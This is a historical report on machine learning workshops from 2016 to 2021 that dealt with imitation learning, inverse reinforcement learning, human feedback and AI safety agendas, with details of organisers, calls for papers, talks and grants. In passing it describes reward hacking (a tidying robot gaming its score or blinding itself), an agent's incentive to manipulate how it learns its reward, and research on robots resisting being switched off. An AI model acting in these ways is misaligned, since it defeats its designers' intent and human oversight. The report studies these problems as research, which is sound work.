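# Machine learning workshops on human intent and their part in AI alignment, 2016–2021

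## What is a machine learning workshop, and what did learning human intent mean in 2016?

A machine learning workshop is a meeting, usually one day long, that runs alongside a large conference and has its own organisers and call for papers, with light review. Between 2016 and 2021, some of these workshops covered imitation learning, learning from human feedback, inferring people's goals from their behaviour, and safe machine learning. Several of their ideas and participants later appeared in work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Workshop participants usually called the subject value alignment, meaning the problem of making a system's objective match what people want.

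One technique from this family, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard part of training chatbots. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits it with making ChatGPT's success possible. Researchers had discussed such methods at workshops years earlier, so the workshops may have helped develop the research. Whether they did depends partly on what a workshop is and how much of the research already existed in 2016.

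### How a workshop works

The workshops met at three conferences: Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, renamed NeurIPS in 2018), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Through 2018, ICLR had a single "Workshop Track" for papers. For its 2019 meeting, it replaced the track with workshops on particular topics, described in that year's call as "informal gatherings of people of similar interests". The relevant workshops from 2016 to 2018 are therefore those at NIPS and ICML.

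A workshop begins as a proposal from a small group of researchers. For its June 2016 workshops in New York, ICML asked for proposals by 12 February that gave a motivation, a tentative schedule, the expected outcomes and the names of invited speakers. The chairs promised decisions by 18 March. They suggested that organisers collect papers by 2 May and notify authors by 16 May, which left two weeks for reviewing. The organisers controlled format and content, "largely autonomous from the main conference", so a few people could decide what a topic included and who would speak about it.

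For its December 2016 meeting in Barcelona, NIPS encouraged workshops on controversial issues, open problems and comparisons of competing approaches (NIPS, 2016). Established topics of wide interest belonged in symposia, which had much larger rooms. Each workshop day had seven hours of sessions, with a break in the middle for conversation, and most workshop rooms held up to 300 people. NIPS preferred proposals with confirmed speakers, contributed papers and plenty of time for discussion, and advised against more than 12 talks a day. A typical programme included invited talks, short talks on submitted papers, a poster session and a panel.

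Getting a workshop accepted was competitive. Packt, a technology publisher, reported 140 proposals to NeurIPS in 2018 and 111 in 2019, of which 51 succeeded. Goldenberg, Nakashole and colleagues (2021) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Workshops* that the chairs accepted 60 of 131 proposals that year. Competition is stronger now, with NeurIPS (2026) accepting 102 of 454 valid proposals. By 2021, organisers were also expected to list the problems they hoped to see solved (NeurIPS, 2021), which may have affected how they worded those problems.

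Getting a paper into a workshop was much easier. In *Your NeurIPS Workshop was Accepted*, a guide for organisers, McAllister and Gal (2023) put the usual acceptance rate at 50 to 90 per cent. They say that reviewing is optional and often only checks that a paper is correct and on topic. They also suggest that organisers disregard a reviewer who wants to reject a novel idea because its experiments are weak. The guide was published after the workshops of 2016–2021, so its figures are only a rough indication of their acceptance rates, but McAllister and Gal present it as a description of typical practice.

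The main track of a conference, which publishes fully reviewed papers in its proceedings, works differently from a workshop. Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, counted 2,425 submissions to the 2016 main track and 568 acceptances, or about 23 per cent. Most papers had six assigned reviewers, who gave separate marks for technical quality, novelty, likely impact and clarity. Authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. Authors could respond to the reviews in writing before a pair of senior researchers, called area chairs, decided whether to accept the paper.

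Most workshop papers are also non-archival, meaning that they do not count as formal publications and researchers may submit the same work elsewhere later. NeurIPS publishes no workshop proceedings, and ICLR's 2019 submission rules expressly allowed papers already presented at workshops without proceedings. A researcher could show a half-finished idea in December and send a fuller version to a main track the next year. Papers also moved from main tracks to workshops. According to the same guide, organisers should consider setting a deadline after the main track's decisions to attract papers it has just rejected. A workshop paper may therefore be an early version of an idea or a complete paper rejected elsewhere, and readers cannot tell which from the programme alone.

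### Four ways to tell a robot what you want

Suppose a household robot has to tidy a living room. In reinforcement learning nobody programs its movements. The robot observes the state of the room, chooses an action, receives a number and gradually changes its behaviour so as to collect higher numbers. The rule by which it chooses its actions, usually a neural network, is its policy. The reward function is the formula that produces the numbers. In the standard version of the problem, which Lambert sets out, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

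r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here sₜ is the state of the room at step t, aₜ is the robot's action, r is the reward function, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Someone has to write r. This is easy for a thermostat, which in Lambert's introductory example earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. It is harder for a robot that tidies. If the robot earns a point for each object it lifts off the floor, it can repeatedly sweep books from the shelf onto the carpet and pick them up again. Scoring highly on the stated reward without doing what the designer intended is called reward hacking. The designer can subtract points for books on the carpet, but the robot may then put a half-finished jigsaw in the bin, and she will not think of every such case. By 2016 researchers had four main ways for a person to convey what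 she wants without writing the whole formula herself.

She can demonstrate the task. In imitation learning, the robot records what a person does in each situation and trains its policy to do the same. Dean Pomerleau's driving system at Carnegie Mellon University is an early example. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes training a small neural network on simulated pictures of roads, and *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned to steer a van in under five minutes by watching a human driver's reactions. The living-room robot could learn where the cups go in the same way. It would have less to guide it in a room where nobody had shown it anything, because it would have copied the movements without learning their purpose.

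Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover the person's purpose. The robot watches the same demonstration and infers the reward function that best explains it. The person cleared the cups but walked around the jigsaw, so the jigsaw probably matters to her. The robot can then work out how to serve that aim in another room. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero for everything fits all behaviour, so any method needs a further principle for choosing among them. Optimality is also a strong assumption, since people often tidy badly. IRL still had a clear practical appeal, which Pieter Abbeel and Ng illustrated with driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*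 (2004). An expert driver can show the right balance between several aims but would struggle to write it down as a formula.

A person who cannot do a task, or does not want to, may still be able to judge how well a robot does it. In evaluative feedback, the person scores the robot's actions while it acts, for instance by pressing a button for "good" or "bad". Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, built on earlier experiments with human rewards, including robot dogs that people trained with clickers. Their program learned to predict the score a human trainer would give and always took the action with the highest predicted score. It looked only one step ahead, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already allowed for an action's later consequences. In the game of Tetris it cleared about 66 lines by its third game, when three of the four other methods in the comparison were still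 clearing none. It learned faster, but two of those methods eventually played far better, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Knox and Stone also noted that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, so an action praised early in training may be criticized later.

Scores have to be consistent to be useful, and people find it hard to say whether a tidying job deserves a six or a seven. In a preference comparison, the robot shows two attempts and the person only has to say which is better. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag used such judgements in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). Their robot demonstrates a policy, and an expert ranks it against others. An algorithm estimates from the rankings how good a policy is, and the robot uses the estimate to build its next attempt. Cheng et al. (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*,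 brought preference learning into reinforcement learning by a different method. The case for comparisons is clearest where the other methods fail. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, give the example of robot swarms, for which an expert can hardly write a reward function or demonstrate the right behaviour but can often still rank what she sees. Each answer carries very little information, but Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, counted this as an advantage because the expert has to supply only a few bits.

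A robot in training needs far more judgements of either kind than a person has the patience to give. A reward model addresses this shortage. It is a network that learns from the judgements a person has already made and then stands in for the reward function. RLHF means training a policy against such a model. Lambert counts TAMER among the first papers with an approach similar to modern RLHF.

People also used a looser term, human-in-the-loop learning, for any method in which people intervene repeatedly while a system learns, including many methods unrelated to robots or rewards. Workshops on learning from people existed before 2016. The 2014 NIPS workshop *Human Propelled Machine Learning* covered teaching software, psychological surveys and image labelling, and its organisers warned that the humans might make mistakes, get lazy or game the system.

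### Alignment in the middle of 2016

The researchers above mostly wanted machines that were easier to train. A smaller number of people had taken up similar questions because they worried about what capable machines might do. Two research agendas from 2016 describe the problem as they saw it.

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office, and it sorts five problems by where the design goes wrong.

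The designer may have written down the wrong objective. The robot might then knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (a negative side effect), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). Alternatively, the designer may be able to judge the results but find it impractical to do so often. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it cannot ask its owners about every object. Amodei and colleagues called this problem scalable oversight. Finally, the objective may be right, but the robot may cause harm because of how it learns. A robot that experiments with mopping should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and one that learned its habits in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift).

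Side effects, reward hacking and scalable oversight concern human intent directly. In each, the machine's objective or the supply of human judgements fails to convey what a person wants. Safe exploration and distributional shift, by contrast, would remain problems even if the designer had stated the goal perfectly. IRL has a modest place in the agenda. Amodei and colleagues discuss a cooperative version, in which a person and a machine work together towards the person's goals, as one possible approach to side effects, but they judge practical systems of that kind to be a long way off.

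The other agenda came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studied the dangers of highly capable AI. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, used two terms from an earlier MIRI agenda. Value specification means getting the right goal into the objective, and error tolerance means avoiding harm when the objective is somewhat wrong. The paper listed eight topics without sorting them by their connection with human intent, but the connection is fairly easy to trace.

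| Topic | What researchers would have to build | Connection with human intent |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | A system that notices when its training data leave a case undecided, and tells its users | Direct: what people want is often the undecided part |
| Robust human imitation | A system that imitates people at complex and difficult tasks | Direct: it learns from demonstrations |
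| Informed oversight | An agent whose actions help an overseer to assess it | Direct: it depends on human judgement |
| Generalizable environmental goals | A system with goals about the world, not about its own sensor readings | Partial: it closes off one kind of reward hacking |
| Conservative concepts | A classifier that leaves out very untypical examples | Partial: it keeps a learned concept close to the examples people chose |
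| Impact measures | An objective that discourages side effects | Partial: it saves people from listing everything they care about |
| Mild optimization | A system that stops when it has done well enough | Slight: it limits the harm from any goal |
| Averting instrumental incentives | A system with no default incentive to deceive its operators or compete for resources | Slight: it protects people's control, whatever the goal |

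The first topic is perhaps the closest to what the workshops would study. Taylor and colleagues explain it with an old parable about an army neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in its photographs stood in sunshine and all the American tanks under cloud, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. A better system would have detected that it had no examples of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and asked for guidance.

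The two agendas overlap considerably, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, but they set different standards for a solution. Amodei and colleagues thought talk of superintelligent machines could lead to imprecise speculation, and they wanted problems that could be studied in experiments on current systems. Taylor and colleagues wanted methods that would still work on systems far more capable than any that existed. They had in mind guarantees as strong as one that a system will make no significant mistakes after a certain period. A reward model that is right most of the time could count as progress by the first standard but fall well short of the second.

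The two groups already had some contact before the NIPS workshops met that December. Taylor and colleagues report that conversations with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, had inspired some of their topics.

### What "incubated" could mean

This report examines whether the workshops of 2016–2021 incubated research that later became part of AI alignment. "Incubate" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

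Playing a part in AI alignment can mean originating an idea. If the workshops did this, the earliest statement of the idea, or of anything equivalent, should be a workshop paper or talk. The four basic methods date from between 1988 and 2011, and the wish to apply machine learning to alignment was in print by the middle of 2016, so none of these originated at the workshops. Only a narrower idea, such as a particular way of combining two of the methods, could have originated there.

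It can mean that the workshops developed an idea that came from somewhere else. Researchers may have brought a rough proposal, met objections, run better experiments and later published a stronger paper. The evidence would be a difference between the workshop version and the later one, along with some reason to think the workshop caused it. The workshop's influence is hard to show because non-archival papers leave little record and conversations at posters aren't recorded.

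It can also mean that the workshops brought people together. Shared programmes and lists of organisers are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of this if the same people already worked in one laboratory or had written papers together.

The conferences hoped for all of these effects. NIPS wanted its 2016 workshops to "stimulate the production of new ideas". In 2021 NeurIPS said good workshops had "helped to crystallize common problems", and described workshops in general as a way for people with common interests to form communities. Hosts have a reason to praise their own events, so these statements are evidence only of what the workshops were for.

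Even a close resemblance between a workshop's ideas and a later alignment method is also weak evidence that the workshop helped produce it. IRL and reward modelling both learn a reward function from people, but Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, found little mention of IRL in the literature on RLHF. They attribute this mainly to the engineering path by which a stable form of RLHF emerged.

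## Who started the safety workshops of 2016 and 2017, and what did they ask for?

Some of the people who wrote the two research agendas of 2016 also organised workshops on the same problems. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, helped run four of them. Three were called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild and took place at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016, at NIPS in Barcelona on 9 December 2016 and at ICML in Sydney on 11 August 2017. The fourth, Aligned Artificial Intelligence, took place at NIPS in Long Beach, California, on 9 December 2017. Learning what people want was barely a topic in the first call for papers, but the fourth workshop was about value alignment.

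### The organisers

Steinhardt (2016) posted the first call for papers, *CfP: ICML Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, on 5 April. He named six organisers: himself and Percy Liang from Stanford, Tom Dietterich from Oregon State University, Adrian Weller from Cambridge, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor from MIRI. Taylor and Critch also wrote MIRI's agenda with two others. ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) gives the same six names and lists the workshop among twelve on the same day, including ones on differential privacy and music. It also lists Liang as an organiser of a workshop on non-convex optimisation that day, so being listed as an organiser does not prove that a person attended.

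MIRI held its own series of meetings, the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* (2016), at its Berkeley offices from 27 May to 17 June, ending just before ICML. The first week was about transparency, or ways for people to understand an AI system's internal states and reasoning. Steinhardt's call used wording similar to the series title, since he hoped for methods that would keep AI systems "robust and beneficial in the long run". The ICML workshop therefore joined an existing discussion and brought it to a conference where most people worked on other things.

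Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Duvenaud of Toronto joined Steinhardt, Weller and Liang to organise the December 2016 meeting. ICML (2017) listed Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller and Smitha Milli, also of Berkeley, as the organisers of the Sydney meeting. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and Duvenaud then organised the Long Beach meeting with David Krueger and Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley. Critch, Taylor and Dietterich did not organise any of these three meetings.

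None of the organisers in June 2016 came from the university, but two of the four in Sydney and two of the five in Long Beach did. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and Dragan all studied how a machine might work out a person's goals. They joined during the months when the wording of the calls changed, but the calls contain no explanation of the change, and the two may be unrelated.

### How the calls changed

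In April 2016 Steinhardt divided the subject into three parts. Robustness meant coping with inputs unlike those in training, including inputs an adversary picks. Adaptation meant detecting and adjusting to large changes in a system's surroundings, even when the new data do not overlap with the training data. Monitoring meant enabling people to judge for themselves whether a large system still works, and to intervene when it does not.

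People's goals came up only indirectly. Steinhardt asked how an agent should act in radically new contexts, "especially given uncertainty about the loss function". A loss function measures error numerically, so minimizing it is much like maximizing a reward function. He also wanted methods that were principled or had performance guarantees. This is close to the standard in MIRI's agenda, but his examples were self-driving cars and surgical assistants rather than machines far more capable than any that existed.

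On 13 September he posted a second call, *CfP: NIPS workshop on Reliable Machine Learning* (Steinhardt, 2016), which added two parts, awareness and value learning. Awareness meant that a system should recognise its own limits and signal when its predictions are no longer reliable. On value learning, Steinhardt asked how to learn a "value function" that balances everything relevant, how a system should act when it is unsure of that function, and how to make the system reflect its users' values. In reinforcement learning, a value function usually means the reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards, but Steinhardt seems to have meant a description of what matters to people. The tidying robot, for example, would need awareness to notice that it had never seen a half-finished jigsaw before, and value learning to find out that the owner wants the jigsaw left alone.

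The conferences published shorter descriptions of the workshops, and these do not always match the calls.

| Meeting | Themes in the conference's description | Further headings in the call for papers |
|---|---|---|
| ICML, June 2016 | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring | None |
| NIPS, December 2016 | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, monitoring | Value learning |
| ICML, August 2017 | Robustness, awareness, adaptation | Monitoring, value alignment, reward hacking, human factors |

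Value learning is missing from both the workshop book that NIPS (2016) generated two days before the Barcelona meeting and the conference's web page, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* (NeurIPS). Neither gives a reason. The organisers may have dropped the topic, or the conference may have printed text they had written before the September call.

The topic returned in 2017 in the full call for the Sydney meeting. In *Final call for Papers for ICML 2017 Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues (2017) listed three themes, followed by questions under seven headings. One heading was value alignment. The heading was new, but its questions were repeated word for word from the September 2016 call. The meeting's page, ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, gives only the three themes and a remark that the organisers would consider each of them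 in the context of "complex human factors".

Two other headings, reward hacking and human factors, also concerned human intent. The organisers asked how to make an objective immune to reward hacking, and what happens to a system's guarantees if the humans who interact with it are "suboptimal or even adversarial". Suboptimal behaviour was already a known difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning. The full call therefore gave more space to human intent in 2017 than in 2016, but the conference's summary gave it hardly any.

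The Sydney call also shows that reviewing was light. Papers could be up to four pages long, and authors could reveal their names to reviewers. Weller (2017), in a message headed *CfP*, circulated the call on 10 July, a week before the second of two deadlines. The first deadline was for people who needed confirmation in time to arrange travel. Authors who met the second would have an answer by 31 July, eleven days before the workshop.

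For the Long Beach workshop, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues changed the title to *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* and began with an analogy between machines and people. They wrote that misaligned incentives are common among humans, so we should expect similar problems with artificial agents. A salesman on commission, for example, may talk customers into buying things they do not need. The organisers' own example was a reinforcement learning agent that "hacks" its reward function.

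They then set out three challenges in value alignment:

- learning complex rewards that reflect human preferences, for instance through inverse reinforcement learning, demonstrations, feedback or human oversight
- engineering reliable systems that can withstand distributional shift, adversarial data and mistaken modelling assumptions
- dealing with bounded rationality and incomplete information, in machines and in their users.

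Bounded rationality means that people and machines have a limited ability to reason. The third challenge included incomplete instructions and users who sometimes make mistakes. Most of the reliability topics of 2016 now came under the second challenge. Its suggested methods included adversarial training, transparency to human inspection and "KWIK-style" learning, in which a program must either predict accurately or report that it cannot. Reliability was now one part of a workshop about values, whereas the official description of the Barcelona workshop a year earlier had presented reliability as its subject and had not mentioned values.

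### The Barcelona programme and its papers

The talks in December 2016 matched the conference's description of the workshop more closely than they matched Steinhardt's call. Several of the twelve were about keeping ordinary machine learning systems working. Martin Zinkevich gave the first talk, *Rules for Reliable Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, 2016). The programme lists D. Sculley for two talks, one on a rubric for scoring systems in production and one on a debugger for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. Mykel Kochenderfer spoke about building and validating an aircraft collision avoidance system.

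Others spoke about adversaries. Ian Goodfellow discussed adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to make a model get them wrong. Yishay Mansour described robust prediction as a zero-sum game in which an adversary corrupts an input using a rule from a finite set, and a predictor tries to recover the truth. In one version the adversary chooses its rule before seeing the input, and in the other it sees the clean input first. Mansour reported efficient, near-optimal strategies for both.

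Steinhardt had said in September that the workshop would bring together human–robot interaction, security, causal inference and multi-agent systems, and the talks covered most of this range. Only one talk, Dragan's *Learning Reliable Objectives* (2016), had a title about learning what people want. The day ended with a session on what makes machine learning hard to rely on in practice.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge that co-sponsored the meeting, counted 29 submitted papers and called all of them "cutting-edge papers in AI safety". As a sponsor, it had a reason to be generous with that label. The organisers had invited papers on reliability, and the contributed talks included one on software bugs and one on experts who misreport their predictions out of self-interest. Researchers could do such work without any interest in the long-term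 dangers of AI. CSER also said that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish, though workshop papers did not count as formal publications.

Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, made a narrower selection. Her *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) lists six papers from the whole conference that she considered relevant to long-term safety. Three came from Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, two from the main track and one from a workshop on deep reinforcement learning. She put four of the six under inverse reinforcement learning.

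Two of those four papers were at the Reliable Machine Learning workshop. Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied an agent's incentive to manipulate the process by which it learns its reward, and Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell asked whether a robot should always let people switch it off. The main-track paper, by Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Dragan, was about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this version of inverse reinforcement learning, the person teaches the robot deliberately, for instance by showing it how to make coffee instead of letting it watch someone make coffee. The fourth paper, by Chelsea Finn and colleagues, was about scalable oversight, and their agent learned from limited human feedback by treating its earlier experience in situations where it had received rewards as if it were an expert's demonstration.

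The third paper from the workshop was about safe exploration. Zachary Lipton and colleagues studied agents that repeat catastrophic mistakes. As an agent improves, it makes these mistakes less often, so its recent experience contains fewer of them. It gradually forgets what they look like and eventually makes one again. Lipton and colleagues added a second model that estimates how likely each state is to lead to a catastrophe within a certain number of steps, an approach they called "intrinsic fear".

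Krakovna thought inverse reinforcement learning was promising, but she hoped for "more varied safety material" at the next NIPS. Her remark is reasonable evidence of what people interested in long-term safety were working on, though it rests on a small sample of papers that she chose herself. The sample included papers by Leike and Lipton, whom she thanked for comments on her article. Her list does show that the reward-learning work reached NIPS by several routes. Hadfield-Menell helped to organise the workshop and co-wrote one of its papers, but his paper on the cooperative method went through full review. Another workshop, The Future of Interactive Machine Learning, met on the same Friday to discuss how people and learning machines interact, and the two workshops had no organisers in common.

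### The Long Beach programme

A year later, the talks had shifted towards people's goals and judgements. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues arranged ten talks, six of which had titles on these subjects. Paul Christiano of OpenAI spoke on "Learning from Human Feedback", and Leike, by then at DeepMind, on "Learning Reward Functions". Owain Evans of Oxford spoke on machine learning for human deliberative judgement, meaning the conclusions people reach when they have time to think. William Saunders and Eric Langlois presented "Finite Supervision Reinforcement Learning".

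Satinder Singh's talk, "Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects in Factored Markov Decision Processes", shows how the speakers turned a vague worry into mathematics. A Markov decision process, the formal model behind the reward formula in the previous section, consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. "Factored" means that each state is made up of separate features, such as whether a vase is intact and whether the carpet is clean. A robot may not know which features its owner minds it changing, but it can ask her. Its regret is how much worse its plan is than the best plan it could have made if it had fully known her wishes. A minimax-regret method picks the questions that make the largest possible regret as small as possible. This addresses the broken vase problem from *Concrete Problems* without requiring the owner to list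 every object in the room.

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, spoke on "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment". An incomplete contract does not cover every situation, usually because nobody can foresee them all. A designer writing a reward function cannot foresee every situation either. The talk suited the workshop, whose organisers had begun with human incentives and asked for work on incomplete instructions.

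The other four talks were closer to the older themes. Hadrien Hendrikx spoke about interrupting groups of learning agents safely, and William Wang about safer classification. Goodfellow and Anqi Liu had both spoken in Barcelona. Goodfellow changed his title from "Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training" to "Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI". Liu spoke both times about covariate shift, in which the inputs change between training and use but the right answer for each input stays the same. Her work fit both a workshop on reliability and one on alignment, so the workshop's new title did not mean that all of the research was new.

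Twelve people presented posters, including Saunders, Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), and the philosopher Amanda Askell, who later worked on the character of Anthropic's Claude models. The programme lists the presenters but no poster titles, so it is evidence that Askell took part but not of what she presented. The last item was an informal discussion of open problems in AI alignment. This might have helped to develop ideas, which is the sense of "incubate" that is hardest to check, but the programme doesn't record who spoke or what they concluded.

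*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which listed Christiano and Leike as its first two authors, had appeared that June and was in the main track of the same Long Beach conference. If they drew on the paper in their talks, the workshop helped to spread an idea that had already been developed, tested and reviewed.

### Who paid

In the September 2016 call, Steinhardt thanked three sponsors: CSER; the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also based at Cambridge; and the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that counted advanced AI among its main concerns. Neither the call nor CSER's account of its co-sponsorship includes an amount. Two of the three sponsors were explicitly concerned with catastrophic risks, which the official description of the workshop did not mention.

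Open Philanthropy published the amounts of four workshop grants from the years up to 2021, all for other meetings. The largest went to Stanford for Machine Learning and Computer Security, a workshop at NIPS in 2017. Open Philanthropy lists it as $6,771, a figure it updated in June 2020. An older version of the record at Good Ventures, the foundation which funds much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, lists $2,539.

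In May 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $3,500 for best-paper awards at Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning, a virtual ICLR workshop. It later recommended $3,000 for another ICLR workshop, Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems, which it expected to bring together experts in machine learning, computer security and AI safety. The smallest grant was $370, which it recommended to Milli for Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning, a virtual workshop at ICML 2020.

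Open Philanthropy placed all four grants under potential risks from advanced AI, but the workshops had wider aims. Kulynych, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning*, were concerned that a system's designers usually have far more power over it than the people it affects. One of their examples was a person who has no way to contest how a model has classified them. This concern also involves whose intentions a machine serves, but the organisers approached it through fairness and participation instead of reward functions.

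The four workshop grants total $13,641. Open Philanthropy, which made them, gave much larger sums directly to researchers. It recommended $500,000 for MIRI in 2016, despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. In December 2019, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, it awarded $1,111,000 over three years for work that Steinhardt led at Berkeley. That is about 80 times the workshop total. Open Philanthropy expected him to fund students working on subjects including robustness, value learning and the aggregation of preferences. Robustness and value learning had been headings in his call of September 2016.

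Safety funding had also reached the organisers before the first workshop. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute recommended $88,050 under Steinhardt's name for a summer programme in applied rationality and cognition (*$11M AI safety research program launched*, Future of Life Institute, 2015). Grants of a few thousand dollars could pay for prizes or travel, but they could not support a research project for long. Workshop grants stayed modest in later years. In June 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $12,545 for an ICML workshop on technical AI governance (*International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop*, Good Ventures, 2025), nearly as much as the four earlier grants combined.

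## What did the workshops on imitation, goals and human feedback study?

A second group of workshops used many of the same methods as the safety workshops, but their organisers mostly wanted to make machines easier to teach. The Future of Interactive Machine Learning was held in 2016. Four workshops on goals, imitation and instruction followed in 2018 and 2019, and Human in the Loop Learning was held every year from 2019 to 2021. Four of the eight calls for papers mentioned safety, usually in a single phrase.

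### Learning through interaction

Kaushik Subramanian (2016) posted the call for the first of these workshops on 2 September 2016, under its earlier name, Future of Interactive Learning Machines. NIPS listed 19 organisers, including Subramanian, Michael Littman, Charles Isbell and Sonia Chernova, compared with five for Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. The organisers believed that fully autonomous agents are difficult and sometimes infeasible to build, so people and machines should solve tasks together. Their examples included search engines, household robots and bionic limbs.

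The organisers mainly wanted to make interactive learning useful by bringing it into real applications and making it easier for people and agents to communicate. Safety appears once in NeurIPS's *The Future of Interactive Machine Learning*, where they asked how to "collaborate safely and successfully across a diverse set of users" but did not say what might go wrong.

Besmira Nushi and colleagues studied systems made of several parts, such as an image captioner, in which it is hard to tell which part caused a mistake. They paid people to simulate a repair to each part, then measured how much the whole system would improve. Subramanian and colleagues used sequences of moves from human players to guide a search program in Pac-Man. Sandy Huang and colleagues, including Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, reversed the usual roles in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) by having a robot choose examples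 of its own behaviour from which a person could infer its reward function, and so predict what it would do in a new situation. Allowing for people's imprecise reasoning helped, but the examples also had to cover the different strategies the robot might use.

Two of the 18 posters came from people who were also working on alignment. One, by David Krueger, Owain Evans, Jan Leike and John Salvatier, was about the cost of human feedback. A reinforcement learning agent normally sees every reward for free, but if a person has to supply the rewards, each one takes up her time. In active reinforcement learning the agent decides at every step whether to look, and it tries to maximise the total of

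rₜ − c qₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, c is the penalty for looking, and qₜ is 1 if the agent looks and 0 otherwise. The agent earns rₜ either way, so it gains only information by looking. A sensible agent would look often at first and stop once another look was unlikely to improve its behaviour enough to outweigh the penalty.

The other poster, by David Abel, Evans, Salvatier and Andreas Stuhlmüller, was about ways for a person to guide or restrain any learning agent without knowing how it works inside. Evans (2017) covered both posters' subjects in slides the following month and described the goal as agents that learn policies "aligned with human preferences" through safe learning. The workshop's call listed active learning and reinforcement learning with a human in the loop, but not alignment. The two posters fit the listed topics as well as they fit alignment, so researchers could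 present the same work as alignment or as interactive learning.

### From rewards to goals

Subramanian, Isbell and Littman later organised Goal Specifications for Reinforcement Learning with Ashley Edwards and Himanshu Sahni. The workshop took place in Stockholm on the morning of 14 July 2018, according to the programme of IJCAI (2018), an AI conference that shared its workshops with ICML that year.

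Edwards (2018), who posted the call, explained that an engineer usually has a goal in mind and must work backwards to a reward function that will lead to it. This is hard for non-experts, and the resulting function is open to reward hacking, a term the organisers used in much the same sense as *Concrete Problems*. They added that a slight change in the environment could produce large and "potentially unsafe" changes in an agent's behaviour.

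This call is the closest of the eight to the previous year's Aligned Artificial Intelligence call. It covers reward hacking, IRL, learning from people and how to communicate an agent's learned goals to humans. The organisers were also interested in doing without numerical rewards. For example, the owner of the tidying robot might show it a photograph of a tidy room, describe the room aloud or draw a sketch. The organisers did not discuss highly capable machines, and they gave as much space to established engineering techniques, such as adding extra rewards to speed up learning, as to the ways a reward can fail.

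The organisers required authors to hide their names during review, which the Sydney safety workshop did not. In a later *Call for Papers* (2018), they made it easier to submit late work by accepting two-page posters until 9 July and promising answers by 10 July, four days before the meeting.

Alignment researchers took part. CHAI (2018), the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, reported that three of its researchers had presented three papers. Adam Gleave and Rohin Shah presented one on inferring a designer's real aim from the flawed reward function she wrote down. The other two papers extended IRL:

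- Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred several reward functions from demonstrations of different tasks. In a simple grid world their method could imitate a task from a single demonstration, where methods that treat each task separately needed hundreds.
- Daniel Filan's paper, which CHAI's *Daniel Filan Presents "Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning"* (2018) summarises, allowed for people who plan in large chunks. Someone who always walks to the kitchen by the same route may go slightly out of her way, and a method that assumes she weighed every step could mistake the detour for a preference. Filan's method stayed accurate in a toy example where the standard one failed. It also predicted the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game of moving between Wikipedia articles by their links.

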